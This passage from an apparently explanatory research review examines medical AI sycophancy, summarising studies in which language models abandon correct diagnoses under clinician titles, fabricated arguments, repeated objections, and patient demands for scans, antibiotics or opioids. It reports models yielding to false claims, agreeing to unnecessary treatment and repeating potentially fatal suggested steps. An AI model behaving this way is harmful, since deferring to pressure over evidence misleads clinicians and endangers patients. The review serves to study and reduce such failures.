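The clinician's title also mattered when the clinician was right. GPT-4o answered 71.4% of the questions correctly with no clinician involved. Its score rose 10.1 points when a specialist named the correct answer, but fell 3.2 points when a medical student named it. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar drop of 4.2 points. Zhu and colleagues infer that the models implicitly rank their own ability above that of junior clinicians and below that of senior ones. They report no confidence intervals, and 3.2 points is ten questions, so chance may explain part of GPT-4o's drop.

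Giving more weight to a specialist than to a student can be reasonable, since specialists presumably make fewer mistakes. A wrong answer from a specialist lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 6.5 points, to 64.9%, so a specialist who was right more than about 39% of the time (6.5 ÷ 16.6) would raise its average score. The weakness is that anyone can claim to be a specialist, and the model cannot check.

Some other cues that influenced GPT-4o have even less to do with the patient. Its persuasion rate was 6.6% for a physician at a leading academic centre and 2.8% for one at a rural community hospital. It adopted wrong answers from US physicians in 10.9% of cases and from Cameroonian physicians in 8.4%. The physician's stated race made little difference.

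Wrong advice also lowers models' accuracy more when it is attributed to clinicians than to lay people. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and 1,035 cases. After each model had given a diagnosis, the researchers presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. Final accuracy was between 4.6 and 38.2 points lower with the clinicians. On the exam cases and one of the two dermatology sets, all four models trained specially for medicine had a larger gap than the three general ones.

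The two messages differed in more than the source they named, so Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini and changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% when the source was described as a clinician and 71.8% when it was described as a lay person. This gap is about half the size of the same model's gap in the main comparison, so the source affects accuracy, but some of the larger differences in the main comparison may come from other wording.

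Zhu and colleagues also invented track records. In the most extreme version, they wrote in the prompt that the model had been wrong and the physician right in all nine earlier cases.

| | Wrong-to-correct, no record | Wrong-to-correct, perfect record | Correct-to-wrong, no record | Correct-to-wrong, perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 59.1% | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 29.9% | 32.5% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
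| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.2% | 69.5% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

Zhu and colleagues take this to show how easily a claim can sway a model. But anyone who believed such a record should defer to the physician almost every time, and all three models usually kept their correct answers. The prompt also changed both records at once, so the experiment can't show whether the physician's successes or the model's failures caused the effect. When the prompt instead stated that the physician had been wrong nine times out of nine, GPT-4o scored 14.3 points below its unaided accuracy even when it was given the correct answer.

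### Fabricated and valid arguments

A doctor who disagrees would normally give reasons. To create reasons for the wrong answers, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that a wrong option was correct and asked it to write a clinician's justification. They did this for all four wrong options on each question. For the right answers they used the explanations supplied with the questions. (*Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?* had already used explanations written by GPT-4 in a similar way.)

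GPT-4o first answered each question by itself, getting 216 right and 92 wrong. In the next turn, a clinician said its answer was wrong and named another, with or without a title and an argument. Each correct answer was challenged four separate times, once with each wrong option, for 864 challenges in all.

| Clinician's message | Correct-to-wrong | Wrong-to-correct |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
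| Answer and title | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| Answer and argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Answer, title and argument | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The clinician's argument had a far larger effect than the clinician's title. The model corrected 86 of its 92 wrong answers when given a valid argument, but it also abandoned almost a third of its correct answers when given a fabricated one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model does not reliably distinguish valid arguments from fabricated ones.

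The 93.5% and 31.2% figures come from different questions, so the gap between them may not show that GPT-4o distinguishes good arguments from bad ones fairly well. GPT-4o had already answered the 92 questions incorrectly, perhaps because the cases pointed only weakly towards any one answer, and on such questions even a bad argument might have changed its answer. To test this, the researchers would have to argue for a second wrong option on those same 92 questions.

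Another experiment gives better evidence that the content of an argument matters. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) ran their own two-direction test on 61 recent case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models without giving them answer options, in 21 configurations that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. When a model gave the correct diagnosis, a scripted clinician argued for a wrong one. Some wrong diagnoses were hard to dismiss according to the published discussion, some conflicted with the patient's data, and others would not have appeared on an expert's list of possible diagnoses.

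In 20 of the 21 configurations, models abandoned more correct answers for the most plausible wrong diagnosis than for weaker ones, so their responses depended on how well the argument fitted the case. Some models still abandoned correct answers often when the alternative was implausible. GPT-4o did so in 78.5% of conversations where no expert would have listed the alternative.

Whether a clinician's reasons make a model more likely to give up a correct diagnosis depends on the model. GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off gave up 45.7% of its correct diagnoses when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician gave none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that explicit reasons may prompt Claude Sonnet 4.5 to examine the claim more critically, but they did not test that. Arguments had the dominant effect in the experiments by Zhu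 and colleagues, but they tested this only on GPT-4o, so it may not hold for every model.

### Three physicians, a committee or a guideline

A single physician who named a wrong answer and gave no reasons overturned only 1.4% of GPT-4o's 216 correct answers. Groups overturned many more. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of each message that only stated disagreement, without naming another answer.

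| GPT-4o's correct-to-wrong rate | Names a wrong answer | Only disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Three physicians | 22.0% | 9.7% |
| Hospital review committee | 24.1% | 29.6% |

The other two models switched away from correct answers more often when three physicians contradicted them than when a committee did. When the three physicians merely disagreed, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 39.8% of its correct answers and Qwen3.7-plus abandoned 28.5%.

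If three physicians in a hospital had each examined a patient and agreed on a diagnosis, their agreement would be good evidence, and a model ought to give it some weight. This experiment used only cases that the model had answered correctly, so every challenge was wrong and every change made the answer worse. It therefore can't show whether the model gave the challenges too much weight.

Fang and colleagues also used written panels of five clinicians who disagreed with each other, at least one of whom supported the correct diagnosis. In a controlled version that kept the clinical facts the same, GPT-5-mini was 59.4% accurate after advice that named only a wrong diagnosis. Its accuracy was 62.4% when one of the five clinicians supported the correct diagnosis, 74.4% with two, 83.2% with three and 90.0% with four. Giving more weight to a diagnosis that more clinicians support is reasonable if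 they judged independently, but a model has no way to determine whether all five reached their views separately or four copied the first.

Zhu and colleagues then added one sentence to the message, saying that the current clinical practice guideline supported the model's original diagnosis. GPT-4o's correct-to-wrong rate fell to between 0% and 1.3%, whatever the source of the disagreement, and the other two models' rates fell below 1%. The prompt did not quote any guideline, and no model looked one up.

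Treating this as a safeguard would be a mistake. The researchers made the claim only when the model was right, so they did not measure how many errors it would have kept from being corrected. They also did not test a false claim that the guideline supported the clinician. If an unverified claim can keep a correct answer from being changed, it could plausibly do the same for a wrong one.

### The same challenge ten times

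In another experiment, GPT-4o gave a correct answer and then received the same objection ten turns in a row, with no new information. The last column is calculated from its accuracy after the tenth turn.

| Repeated message | Changed its answer at least once | Wrong after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| "I disagree with your diagnosis" | 22.7% | 13.4% |
| The user is a physician | 9.7% | 6.9% |
| The user is a senior physician in the specialty | 8.3% | 6.0% |
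| Other physicians all agree with the user | 15.7% | 13.9% |
| The user names a wrong answer | 16.0% | 15.9% |

In the ten-turn test, a physician, senior or not, changed fewer of the model's answers than a user who merely disagreed. Titles had strengthened the pressure in the earlier experiment, but there the clinician named an answer, while the physicians in the ten-turn test only said that the model was wrong. Perhaps a title adds weight to a specific diagnosis but little to a bare objection. Zhu and colleagues did not test a title together with a named answer over ten turns.

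A bare objection caused the most changes of answer, but by the tenth turn GPT-4o had returned to the correct answer in about four in ten of the conversations where it had abandoned it. When the user named a wrong answer, GPT-4o hardly ever returned to the correct one. The first change typically came around the fourth to sixth turn, so a test that stops after one objection would miss most of these changes. Other studies of repeated pressure have found similar losses in longer medical conversations.

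### Stated confidence

The models in these experiments gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer, but the scores would have been little help to a doctor trying to recognise when a model had been persuaded. In high-risk cases with strong evidence, when GPT-4o was told that the physician had a perfect record, its average confidence was 91.5 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

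That is one of the smallest gaps in the set. The researchers varied how strong the evidence was. With the same physician and evidence at 55% instead of 95%, the averages were 72.1 and 77.2. The model's stated confidence mostly followed the strength of the evidence in the prompt. The figures for wrong answers also appear to include mistakes that GPT-4o would have made without the physician, so they don't show only the errors that the physician persuaded it to make. Still, an average difference of five points would not help a doctor judge a single answer.

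GPT-4o's confidence was a better indicator of whether its decision was correct when it was given a valid argument. When an attending physician gave only an answer, the model's confidence was 2.1 points higher for correct decisions than for wrong ones. With a valid argument, the gap was 11.5 points. This has limited practical use, since a doctor who was sure of having a valid argument would not need the model's confidence.

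A model may abandon a diagnosis after an objection even if it was highly confident at first. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models that gave a diagnosis their top confidence rating later abandoned it in 1.9% of conversations without disagreement. When a simulated patient objected without naming an alternative, the figure ranged from 26.7% to 93.5%, depending on the model. The models gave almost every leading diagnosis one of the top two ratings out of five, so the ratings did not separate firm diagnoses from doubtful ones very well.

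### How often the clinician has to be right

The effect of disagreement on accuracy depends on how often the person who disagrees is right. Suppose that doctors challenge GPT-4o and always give reasons. A share q of the challenges are right and correct an error. The rest, 1 − q, attack a correct answer. With the rates for arguments without a title, the net change in correct answers per challenge is

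0.935q − 0.312(1 − q).

This is zero when q = 0.312 ÷ (0.935 + 0.312), or about 25%.

| Share of challenges that are right | Errors corrected per 100 challenges | Correct answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.4 | 28.1 | −18.7 |
| 25% | 23.4 | 23.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 46.8 | 15.6 | +31.2 |
| 75% | 70.1 | 7.8 | +62.3 |

A model that never changed its answer would score zero in every row, so it would be the better choice only if fewer than a quarter of the challenges were right. Suppose instead that a model changed its answer in response to arguments as rarely as GPT-4o did in response to bare answers (19.6% of the time when the challenge was right and 1.2% when it was wrong). It would do net harm only if fewer than about 6% of the challenges were right, but with half of them right it would gain only 9 correct answers per 100 challenges instead of 31.

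How often a challenge is right depends on how accurate both the doctor and the AI are. In the invented example of 100 cases earlier in this report, only the AI was right in 20 cases and only the doctor in 10, so a doctor who challenged the AI in all 30 would be right a third of the time. At GPT-4o's rates, the AI would then correct about 9 errors and lose about 6 correct answers, raising its score from 80 to 83. If only the AI were right in 27 of those 30 cases and only the doctor in 3, it would correct about 3 errors and lose about 8 correct answers at the same rates. The more accurate a model becomes, the more often people who disagree with it will be wrong, and the more selective it has to be about changing its answer.

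The calculation assumes that fabricated arguments are as persuasive as honest mistakes. GPT-4o wrote the fabricated arguments on request, fluently and in detail. A busy doctor's mistaken reasons might be vaguer and less persuasive, or they might be more persuasive, because a doctor who is honestly wrong can usually point to something in the case. The calculation also leaves out challenges in which both sides are wrong, assumes that the rates don't change with the mix of challenges, and counts every diagnosis equally. Sampling error alone makes the 25% break-even point uncertain, since rough intervals around the two rates would put it anywhere from about 20% to 30%.

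Lopez and colleagues' results show how much it can vary between models and cases. The table applies the same formula to their figures for correct diagnoses and for plausible but wrong ones, both argued with reasons.

| | Corrected after a right argument | Lost after a wrong argument | Break-even share | Net change per 100 challenges if half are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 49% | +1.5 |
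| GPT-5, reasoning off | 86.4% | 45.7% | 35% | +20 |
| GPT-5, reasoning on | 26–28% | 6–7% | 17–22% | about +10 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning on | 11.9% | 6.6% | 36% | +2.7 |

GPT-4o lost 97.0% of its correct diagnoses here and 31.2% in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The cases here were harder, the model had no list of options, and the wrong diagnoses were the most plausible ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues averaged their result over four wrong diagnoses. On cases like these, a doctor could learn almost nothing from GPT-4o's agreement, because the model agreed whether or not the doctor was right.

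Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead and much harder to correct. If only a fifth of doctors' challenges were right, reasoning would be clearly preferable, since the version without it would lose about 19 correct answers net per 100 challenges. If half were right, the version without reasoning would gain twice as many correct answers as the version with it. Which version is better therefore depends on how often the doctors using it are right when they challenge it. Lopez and colleagues recommend training doctors to get the model's opinion before giving their own if it readily agrees, and to treat it as a separate second opinion rather than debate with it if it rarely changes its answer.

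A better model would correct more errors without losing more correct answers, and changing the wording of the prompt may help. In another part of the study, the models received a clinician's list of diagnoses along with the case. When that list left out the correct disease, GPT-5 without reasoning listed it in 65.1% of cases, compared with 75.5% when it saw no clinician's list. The loss disappeared when the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in this reasoning. With the same statement added, the models still benefited about as much from lists that included the correct disease. A hospital could therefore add the statement automatically, whether or not the doctor felt unsure.

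A model can also repeat a mistaken clinician's suggestions about what to do next. The same lists included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, which physicians had graded by their potential for harm. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%. A calculation that counts only correct diagnoses would leave out these errors.

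### Scripts and real disagreements

Every question in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues came with five options, one of them correct. A clinician who names an option therefore adds no disease to the list the model already has. In practice, no such list exists. Fang and colleagues found that their seven models averaged 76.9% accuracy with options and 57.0% without them. On the 62 cases they took from MedBullets, the source Zhu and colleagues used, the averages were 63.1% and 39.3%. Without options, a model makes more errors for a clinician to correct, and the clinician can help by naming a disease the model missed.

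The messages were also scripted, so no clinician replied when the model defended its answer or dropped an objection after hearing a good reason. More importantly, the clinicians never supplied a new finding. A real doctor may disagree because the patient has a rash that the typed summary left out, and a model that changes its diagnosis when given this information is responding correctly. These experiments measure how models respond to opinions and arguments about facts already provided to them.

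For the same reason, a model may keep a wrong answer without favouring its own work. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-4o its 92 wrong answers beside a physician's correct ones and asked it to judge between them as a third party. It chose the answer labelled as the AI's about 70% of the time, regardless of their order. They interpret this as a preference for its earlier judgement. But without the labels it still picked the correct answer in only 34.8% of cases, compared with about 30% with them. It probably kept most of its wrong answers because it misjudged the same cases in the same way again.

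The results on arguments, confidence and repeated pressure come from GPT-4o alone, and GPT-5's behaviour in the study by Lopez and colleagues suggests they may not apply to newer models. The results on titles, track records and groups are more general, since Claude Sonnet 5 responded at least as strongly as GPT-4o to several of these cues.

There is little evidence from real clinicians. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which researchers encouraged 70 doctors to challenge the adapted chatbot, and 53 of them wrote to it beyond what the task required. Some thanked the chatbot or complimented it on a thought, more often when they had given their own opinion first. The published analysis does not report how often doctors disputed a diagnosis or how the chatbot responded.

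Lopez and colleagues reused 92 of the doctors' written answers from that trial. In 25 of them, the doctor had missed both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. The researchers gave GPT-4o each vignette 20 times with the doctor's answer and 20 times without, and found effects similar to those of their constructed lists. Real mistakes can therefore mislead a model, at least when it receives them along with the case. But these doctors were answering a questionnaire and were not trying to change the model's answer.

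## Pressure repeated over a conversation

People who disagree with a chatbot often do so more than once. In the ten-turn test, most of GPT-4o's changes of answer came only after repeated objections. Other researchers have tested many more models under repeated pressure, sometimes using simulated patients who want a scan, a prescription or agreement with their own diagnosis.

### How a multi-turn test works

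The usual design has four steps.

1. The model receives a case and gives a first answer.
2. The researchers keep the cases that the model answered correctly.
3. A script, or another language model playing a doctor or patient, objects several times without adding any medical facts.
4. The researchers record the model's answer after each objection, which shows whether it changed, when it changed and whether it changed back.

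*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes MED-STRESS, which used this design to test nine models on 800 medical questions. In each conversation, the user raised three objections of the same type. The four types were asking the model to check its answer, posing as a senior doctor who disagreed, giving a plausible but false physiological argument, and warning that a wrong answer was safer for the patient.

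A model fails on a case if any of its later answers is wrong, given that its first answer was right. If ŷ₀ is the first answer, ŷₜ the answer after objection t, y* the correct answer and T the number of objections, a failure is

ŷₜ ≠ y* for at least one t from 1 to T, given ŷ₀ = y*.

A case counts as a failure if the model gives a wrong answer at any turn, even if it later returns to the right one, so the number of failures can only rise as the conversation gets longer. Suppose a model had a 5% chance of giving a wrong answer at each turn, whatever the user wrote. It would fail on 14% of cases after three turns and 40% after ten (1 − 0.95ᵀ, where T is the number of turns), even though it was no more likely to agree with the user at the end than at the start. Failure rates from conversations of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

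This definition also excludes useful revisions, since every case starts with a correct answer. The 1.2 million trials in *Why LLMs Give In* have the same limitation.

Xiao and colleagues based their main results on a more forgiving measure, the share of initially correct answers that are wrong at a particular turn, which can fall again if the model recovers. After the third objection, GPT-4o was wrong on 16% of these questions when the user had only asked it to check, 58% after safety warnings, 63% after false arguments and 96% after objections from the senior doctor. With the senior doctor, the share averaged only about 45% over the first two turns, so a shorter test would have shown a much smaller effect. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a specialist's title changed far fewer of GPT-4o's answers, which suggests that the wording of the senior doctor's messages mattered as well as the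 rank.

| | First answer right | Right answers kept after three objections |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.8% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.6% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 1.6% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge and resistance to pressure are separate abilities. However, the first column is a poor measure of knowledge because they chose questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had all already answered correctly, so those three were bound to score close to 100%. The better evidence is that the three models kept 42%, 63% and 92% of their right answers under pressure, although they had all known the answers.

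### When the answer changes

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models with four pushbacks of increasing force. The models diagnosed cases from 897 published reports and answered 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. The user first expressed mild confusion, then restated a doubt or misconception, then offered a personal anecdote, and finally questioned the AI's credibility. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the pushbacks and judged whether the model changed its answer in each reply.

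The researchers introduced a measure called Resistance, which is the share of all cases in which the model has not yet changed its answer by a given turn:

Resistance(t) = cases with no change up to and including pushback t ÷ all cases.

Resistance includes cases that the model got wrong at first, so a high score indicates consistency rather than accuracy. Like the MED-STRESS definition of failure, it ignores any later return to the first answer.

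| Resistance on the case reports | Pushback 1 | Pushback 2 | Pushback 3 | Pushback 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 94.2% | 83.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 57.5% | 46.3% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 25.6% | 19.1% | 16.1% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro changed similar shares of their answers, 17% and 19%. The average turn of the first change was also nearly the same, at 4.55 for GPT-5 and 4.56 for Gemini 3 Pro. This average counts a case with no change as turn 5, and equals 1 plus the sum of the four Resistance figures (as proportions). But GPT-5 had its largest drop, 7 points, at the first sign of confusion, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points after the anecdote. The difference could matter in practice, since many users will say they are confused and fewer will argue for four turns.

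Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more than half of its diagnoses after the mildest pushback. Kim and colleagues had turned off its extended reasoning and capped its replies at 300 tokens (roughly 200 words), while the OpenAI and Google models ran on their default settings. This difference in settings may explain some of the gap between the companies' models.

All the OpenAI and Google models changed their answers more often on the research questions than on the case reports, and GPT-5's Resistance ended at 17.4%. It abandoned 88.4% of its right answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that models are paradoxically more confident when they defend wrong answers. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and keep it, as Kim and colleagues noticed, and "maybe" is probably wrong for most questions in a set with clear answers. A user who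 objects to "maybe" has little to contradict, so the models could keep these wrong answers without being especially confident in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

### One question spread over several turns

A worried patient may ask about one disease after another rather than repeat the same objection. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* by splitting multiple-choice questions into several turns. They tested 17 models on two sets of exam questions and one set of clinical cases from *JAMA*-family journals.

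In the first test, the model chooses between the right answer and one wrong option. If it chooses correctly, the user introduces another wrong option and asks the model to stick or switch. This continues until the model switches or has rejected every wrong option. In the second test, the right answer is missing, so the model should stick with "none of the above". The third test checks flexibility. After the model chooses "none of the above", the user offers either the right answer or another wrong one.

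The table gives results for MedQA, the set of US licensing-exam questions.

| | Right, all options at once | Right, options one by one | Switched to the right answer | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 47.7% | 49.2% |
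| Average of 17 models | 57.4% | 41.0% | 65.7% | 36.3% |

Choosing between two options is easier than choosing among five, and every model was more accurate on a single pair. The loss comes from having to choose correctly at every step. A model that chose correctly 95% of the time at each of four steps would get only 81% of the questions right. Guo and colleagues call this loss a "conversation tax", and 14 of the 17 models showed it on MedQA.

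The average overstates how much accuracy most models lost. Three versions of Qwen 3 finished with about 6% right on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets, close to what tossing a coin at every turn would produce (6.25% over four choices and 12.5% over three). They also switched about half the time, whether or not the new option was right. This looks more like trouble with the stick-or-switch format than a response to pressure. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA falls from 16.4 points to less than 8.

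The models kept a right answer more often than they kept rejecting every option. GPT-5.2 stayed with "none of the above" through all the wrong suggestions on 69.5% of MedQA questions and 49.0% of the journal cases, compared with 89.8% and 76.2% when it had a right answer to keep. Guo and colleagues also report how far these rates fell from a baseline with all options shown at once. But the baseline figures in their table are identical to those for ordinary accuracy, so the reported falls are unreliable.

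The flexibility results are more encouraging than the paper's description of them. On MedQA, the models accepted right answers an average of 29 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and GPT-5.2's gap was 89 points. Guo and colleagues write that most models tended towards "blind switching", accepting right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. That description fits the three Qwen models and two very small ones. On the harder journal cases, GPT-5.2's gap narrowed to 73 points because it accepted 20.1% of the wrong suggestions. GPT-4o accepted 53.0% of them.

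### Misleading context and later challenges

*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* introduces MedQA-Followup, which distinguishes shallow robustness, the ability to resist misleading context at the beginning, from deep robustness, the ability to stay accurate when a user challenges the answer in later turns. Five models performed reasonably well with misleading context at the beginning but much worse with later challenges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 13.5% in the worst case. Random guessing among five options would give 20%, so the conversation must have drawn the model towards particular wrong answers.

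The test also compared misleading material that named an answer with material that only changed the context. The indirect form was often more harmful. Perhaps models assess an explicit suggestion as an opinion but accept background information as part of the case. If so, a test that uses only open disagreement will underestimate the problem. Repeated interventions lowered some models' accuracy further, while other models partly recovered or even improved. Counting only the first time a model changed its answer would have missed these differences.

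### Patients who ask for unnecessary treatment

A patient may accept the diagnosis and still want a test or treatment that would not help. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,425 emergency consultations, each with one of 19 models as the doctor. One patient had a migraine-type headache without warning signs and wanted a CT scan. Another wanted antibiotics for sinus symptoms that were probably viral, and a third wanted opioids for back pain after lifting something.

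Gemini 2.5 Flash played every patient. It was told never to accept a refusal and to return to the request after each reply, for ten exchanges. The patient might express fear, describe what other doctors had done, challenge the doctor's judgement, treat the request as already agreed or cite supposed research. The doctor was given the relevant clinical guideline and told to show empathy.

| Request | Doctor agreed (95% interval) |
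|---|---|
| CT scan | 44.0% (39.6 to 48.5) |
| Antibiotics | 37.9% (33.7 to 42.3) |
| Opioids | 27.2% (23.4 to 31.3) |

The models behind these averages varied widely. Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed in all 75 of its consultations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never did. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the CT scan in 13 of 25 consultations. The averages therefore depend heavily on which 19 models the researchers included, and the intervals in the table don't account for that.

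Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist opioid requests more because the harm is immediate and widely discussed, whereas the harm from an unnecessary scan is delayed and less visible. This is plausible, but the three requests involved different patients, symptoms and guidelines, so the experiment can't isolate the reason. The five tactics had similar success rates, between 35.1% and 39.3%. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more between tactics, so smaller differences may exist.

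Four models appear in both this experiment and the one by Kim and colleagues, and the results are very different.

| | Changed its diagnosis after four pushbacks | Agreed to an unnecessary request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 36.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most likely of the four models to change a diagnosis and the least likely to agree to an unnecessary request. This may be because the simulated doctor had a written guideline to rely on, while the model had no rule for which diagnosis to defend. Neither experiment can be used to rank models on sycophancy in general, so a hospital would need to test models on the kind of disagreement it expects.

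SycoEval-EM also contains no patient who should get what they ask for, so a model that refused every scan would score as well as one that recognised when a scan was needed. The AI judges did rate all 75 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals as appropriate, meaning that the model addressed the patient's concern and gave an explanation or an alternative. A test for excessive caution would need to include patients whose headaches justify a scan.

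*MedPRESS* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, with 600 five-turn dialogues and 20 models. Its simulated patients demand medication, defend their self-care plans or resist advice to seek medical help. They first cite personal experience, then what other people do, then claim to have outside evidence, and finally challenge the model directly. The models often shifted towards unsafe agreement, though this varied greatly with model type and size. The patients who resist care are an important addition because a model that agrees with them could delay urgent treatment.

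### Patients with a diagnosis in mind

If models respond to how well a claim fits the case, they should accept an absurd diagnosis less often than a plausible one. *The Patient Is Always Right?* tests this with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which the paper describes as the current free versions of the two most widely used chatbots. The researchers rewrote 1,391 cases in the first person and had a simulated patient insist on a false diagnosis for three turns. The diagnosis was a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome".

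On average, the models adopted the close alternative as their leading diagnosis in 32.1% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. The table also includes changes to a third diagnosis that the patient had not suggested.

| | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient named a close alternative | Adopted the invented condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
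| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

The two commercial models were good at rejecting imaginary diseases. Six of the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) sometimes accepted them, and four did so more often than they accepted a real but unrelated disease. This may be because a real disease has known symptoms that a model can check against the case, while an invented one has none. The researchers did not test this explanation.

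Counting only the cases in which a model adopts the patient's belief misses much of the instability. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the invented condition in 2.8% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0%. Some of those changes would have happened without pressure. With a control patient who only asked a neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna still abandoned 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most confidently. Without this control, the researchers could have mistaken ordinary variation for sycophancy.

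Changing a diagnosis doesn't lower accuracy if the first one was already wrong. On the MedQA cases, pressure towards a close alternative lowered the nine models' accuracy by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points. The two commercial models each lost about 12 points, roughly the same as two much smaller Qwen models. Newer models therefore still change their diagnoses under pressure when the claim is plausible, even though they resist absurd claims.

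The patient's manner made a large difference here, unlike in SycoEval-EM. Models adopted the belief in 43.0% of conversations with a patient who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed. The averages for the other three personalities were between 12.6% and 21.9%. When the patient disagreed without naming a disease, models still changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations.

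### Causes and remedies

Kim, Guo, Peng and their colleagues suspect that training with human feedback contributes to the problem. In this training, people compare a model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If people prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. None of them compared the same model before and after such training, so their experiments don't test this explanation.

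The evidence on other causes is mixed. Larger Llama models changed their diagnoses less often than smaller ones in the graded-belief study, but Qwen3-4B kept far more right answers than the larger Qwen3-30B in MED-STRESS. Additional medical training helped MedGemma, which did better than Gemma 3, but the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 kept only 7.2% of its right answers in MED-STRESS.

The easiest remedy is a better system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Xiao and colleagues wrote one that told models to put evidence ahead of social pressure. The share of right answers that GPT-4o kept in MED-STRESS rose from 41.5% to 92.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 62.7% to 96.6%. Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 1.6% to 8.0%. *MedPRESS* also reports that prompts against sycophancy helped several models but did not eliminate unsafe agreement.

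Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, training the existing model further on examples of DeepSeek-R1 maintaining correct answers under pressure. Llama then kept 99.8% of its right answers. When they trained it only on DeepSeek-R1's correct first answers and reasoning, without the later objections, it kept 6.4%. Training on better reasoning about the case was evidently not enough without examples of resistance.

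The result held when GPT-4o reworded the objections or translated them into other languages, but these were still the same four types of objection. On a separate test of general misinformation, the fine-tuned model kept between 63% and 86% of its initial beliefs, compared with 25% to 50% before training. This was still far from its near-perfect score on the kind of pressure it had trained on.

Resistance is only useful if the model still accepts valid corrections. Xiao and colleagues gave models valid clinical evidence against their wrong answers and compared their method, R-FT, with two of other researchers' training methods, PBT and DuET-PD. The last column below is the average of the other two, which would be the success rate if half of all challenges were valid. The average is valid only if both tests used the same fine-tuned Llama models, which the published scores suggest.

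| Training method | Kept a right answer under pressure | Accepted a valid correction | Success if half the challenges are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-FT | 99.8% | 59.7% | 79.8% |
| PBT | 61.4% | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| DuET-PD | 11.2% | 98.0% | 54.6% |

R-FT would perform better unless more than about two-thirds of the challenges were valid. But a model that rejects four in ten corrections supported by clinical evidence would be poorly suited to collaboration, especially if its answers sounded certain. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the original Llama accepted the same corrections, so it is unclear how much of this resistance came from the training. They also don't report this test for the system prompt, which produced large gains for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but may also make them reject more valid corrections.

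A model could in principle score 100% on both accepting valid corrections and rejecting misleading objections, because in this test only the valid corrections came with evidence. To learn the difference, it would probably need examples of both in training.

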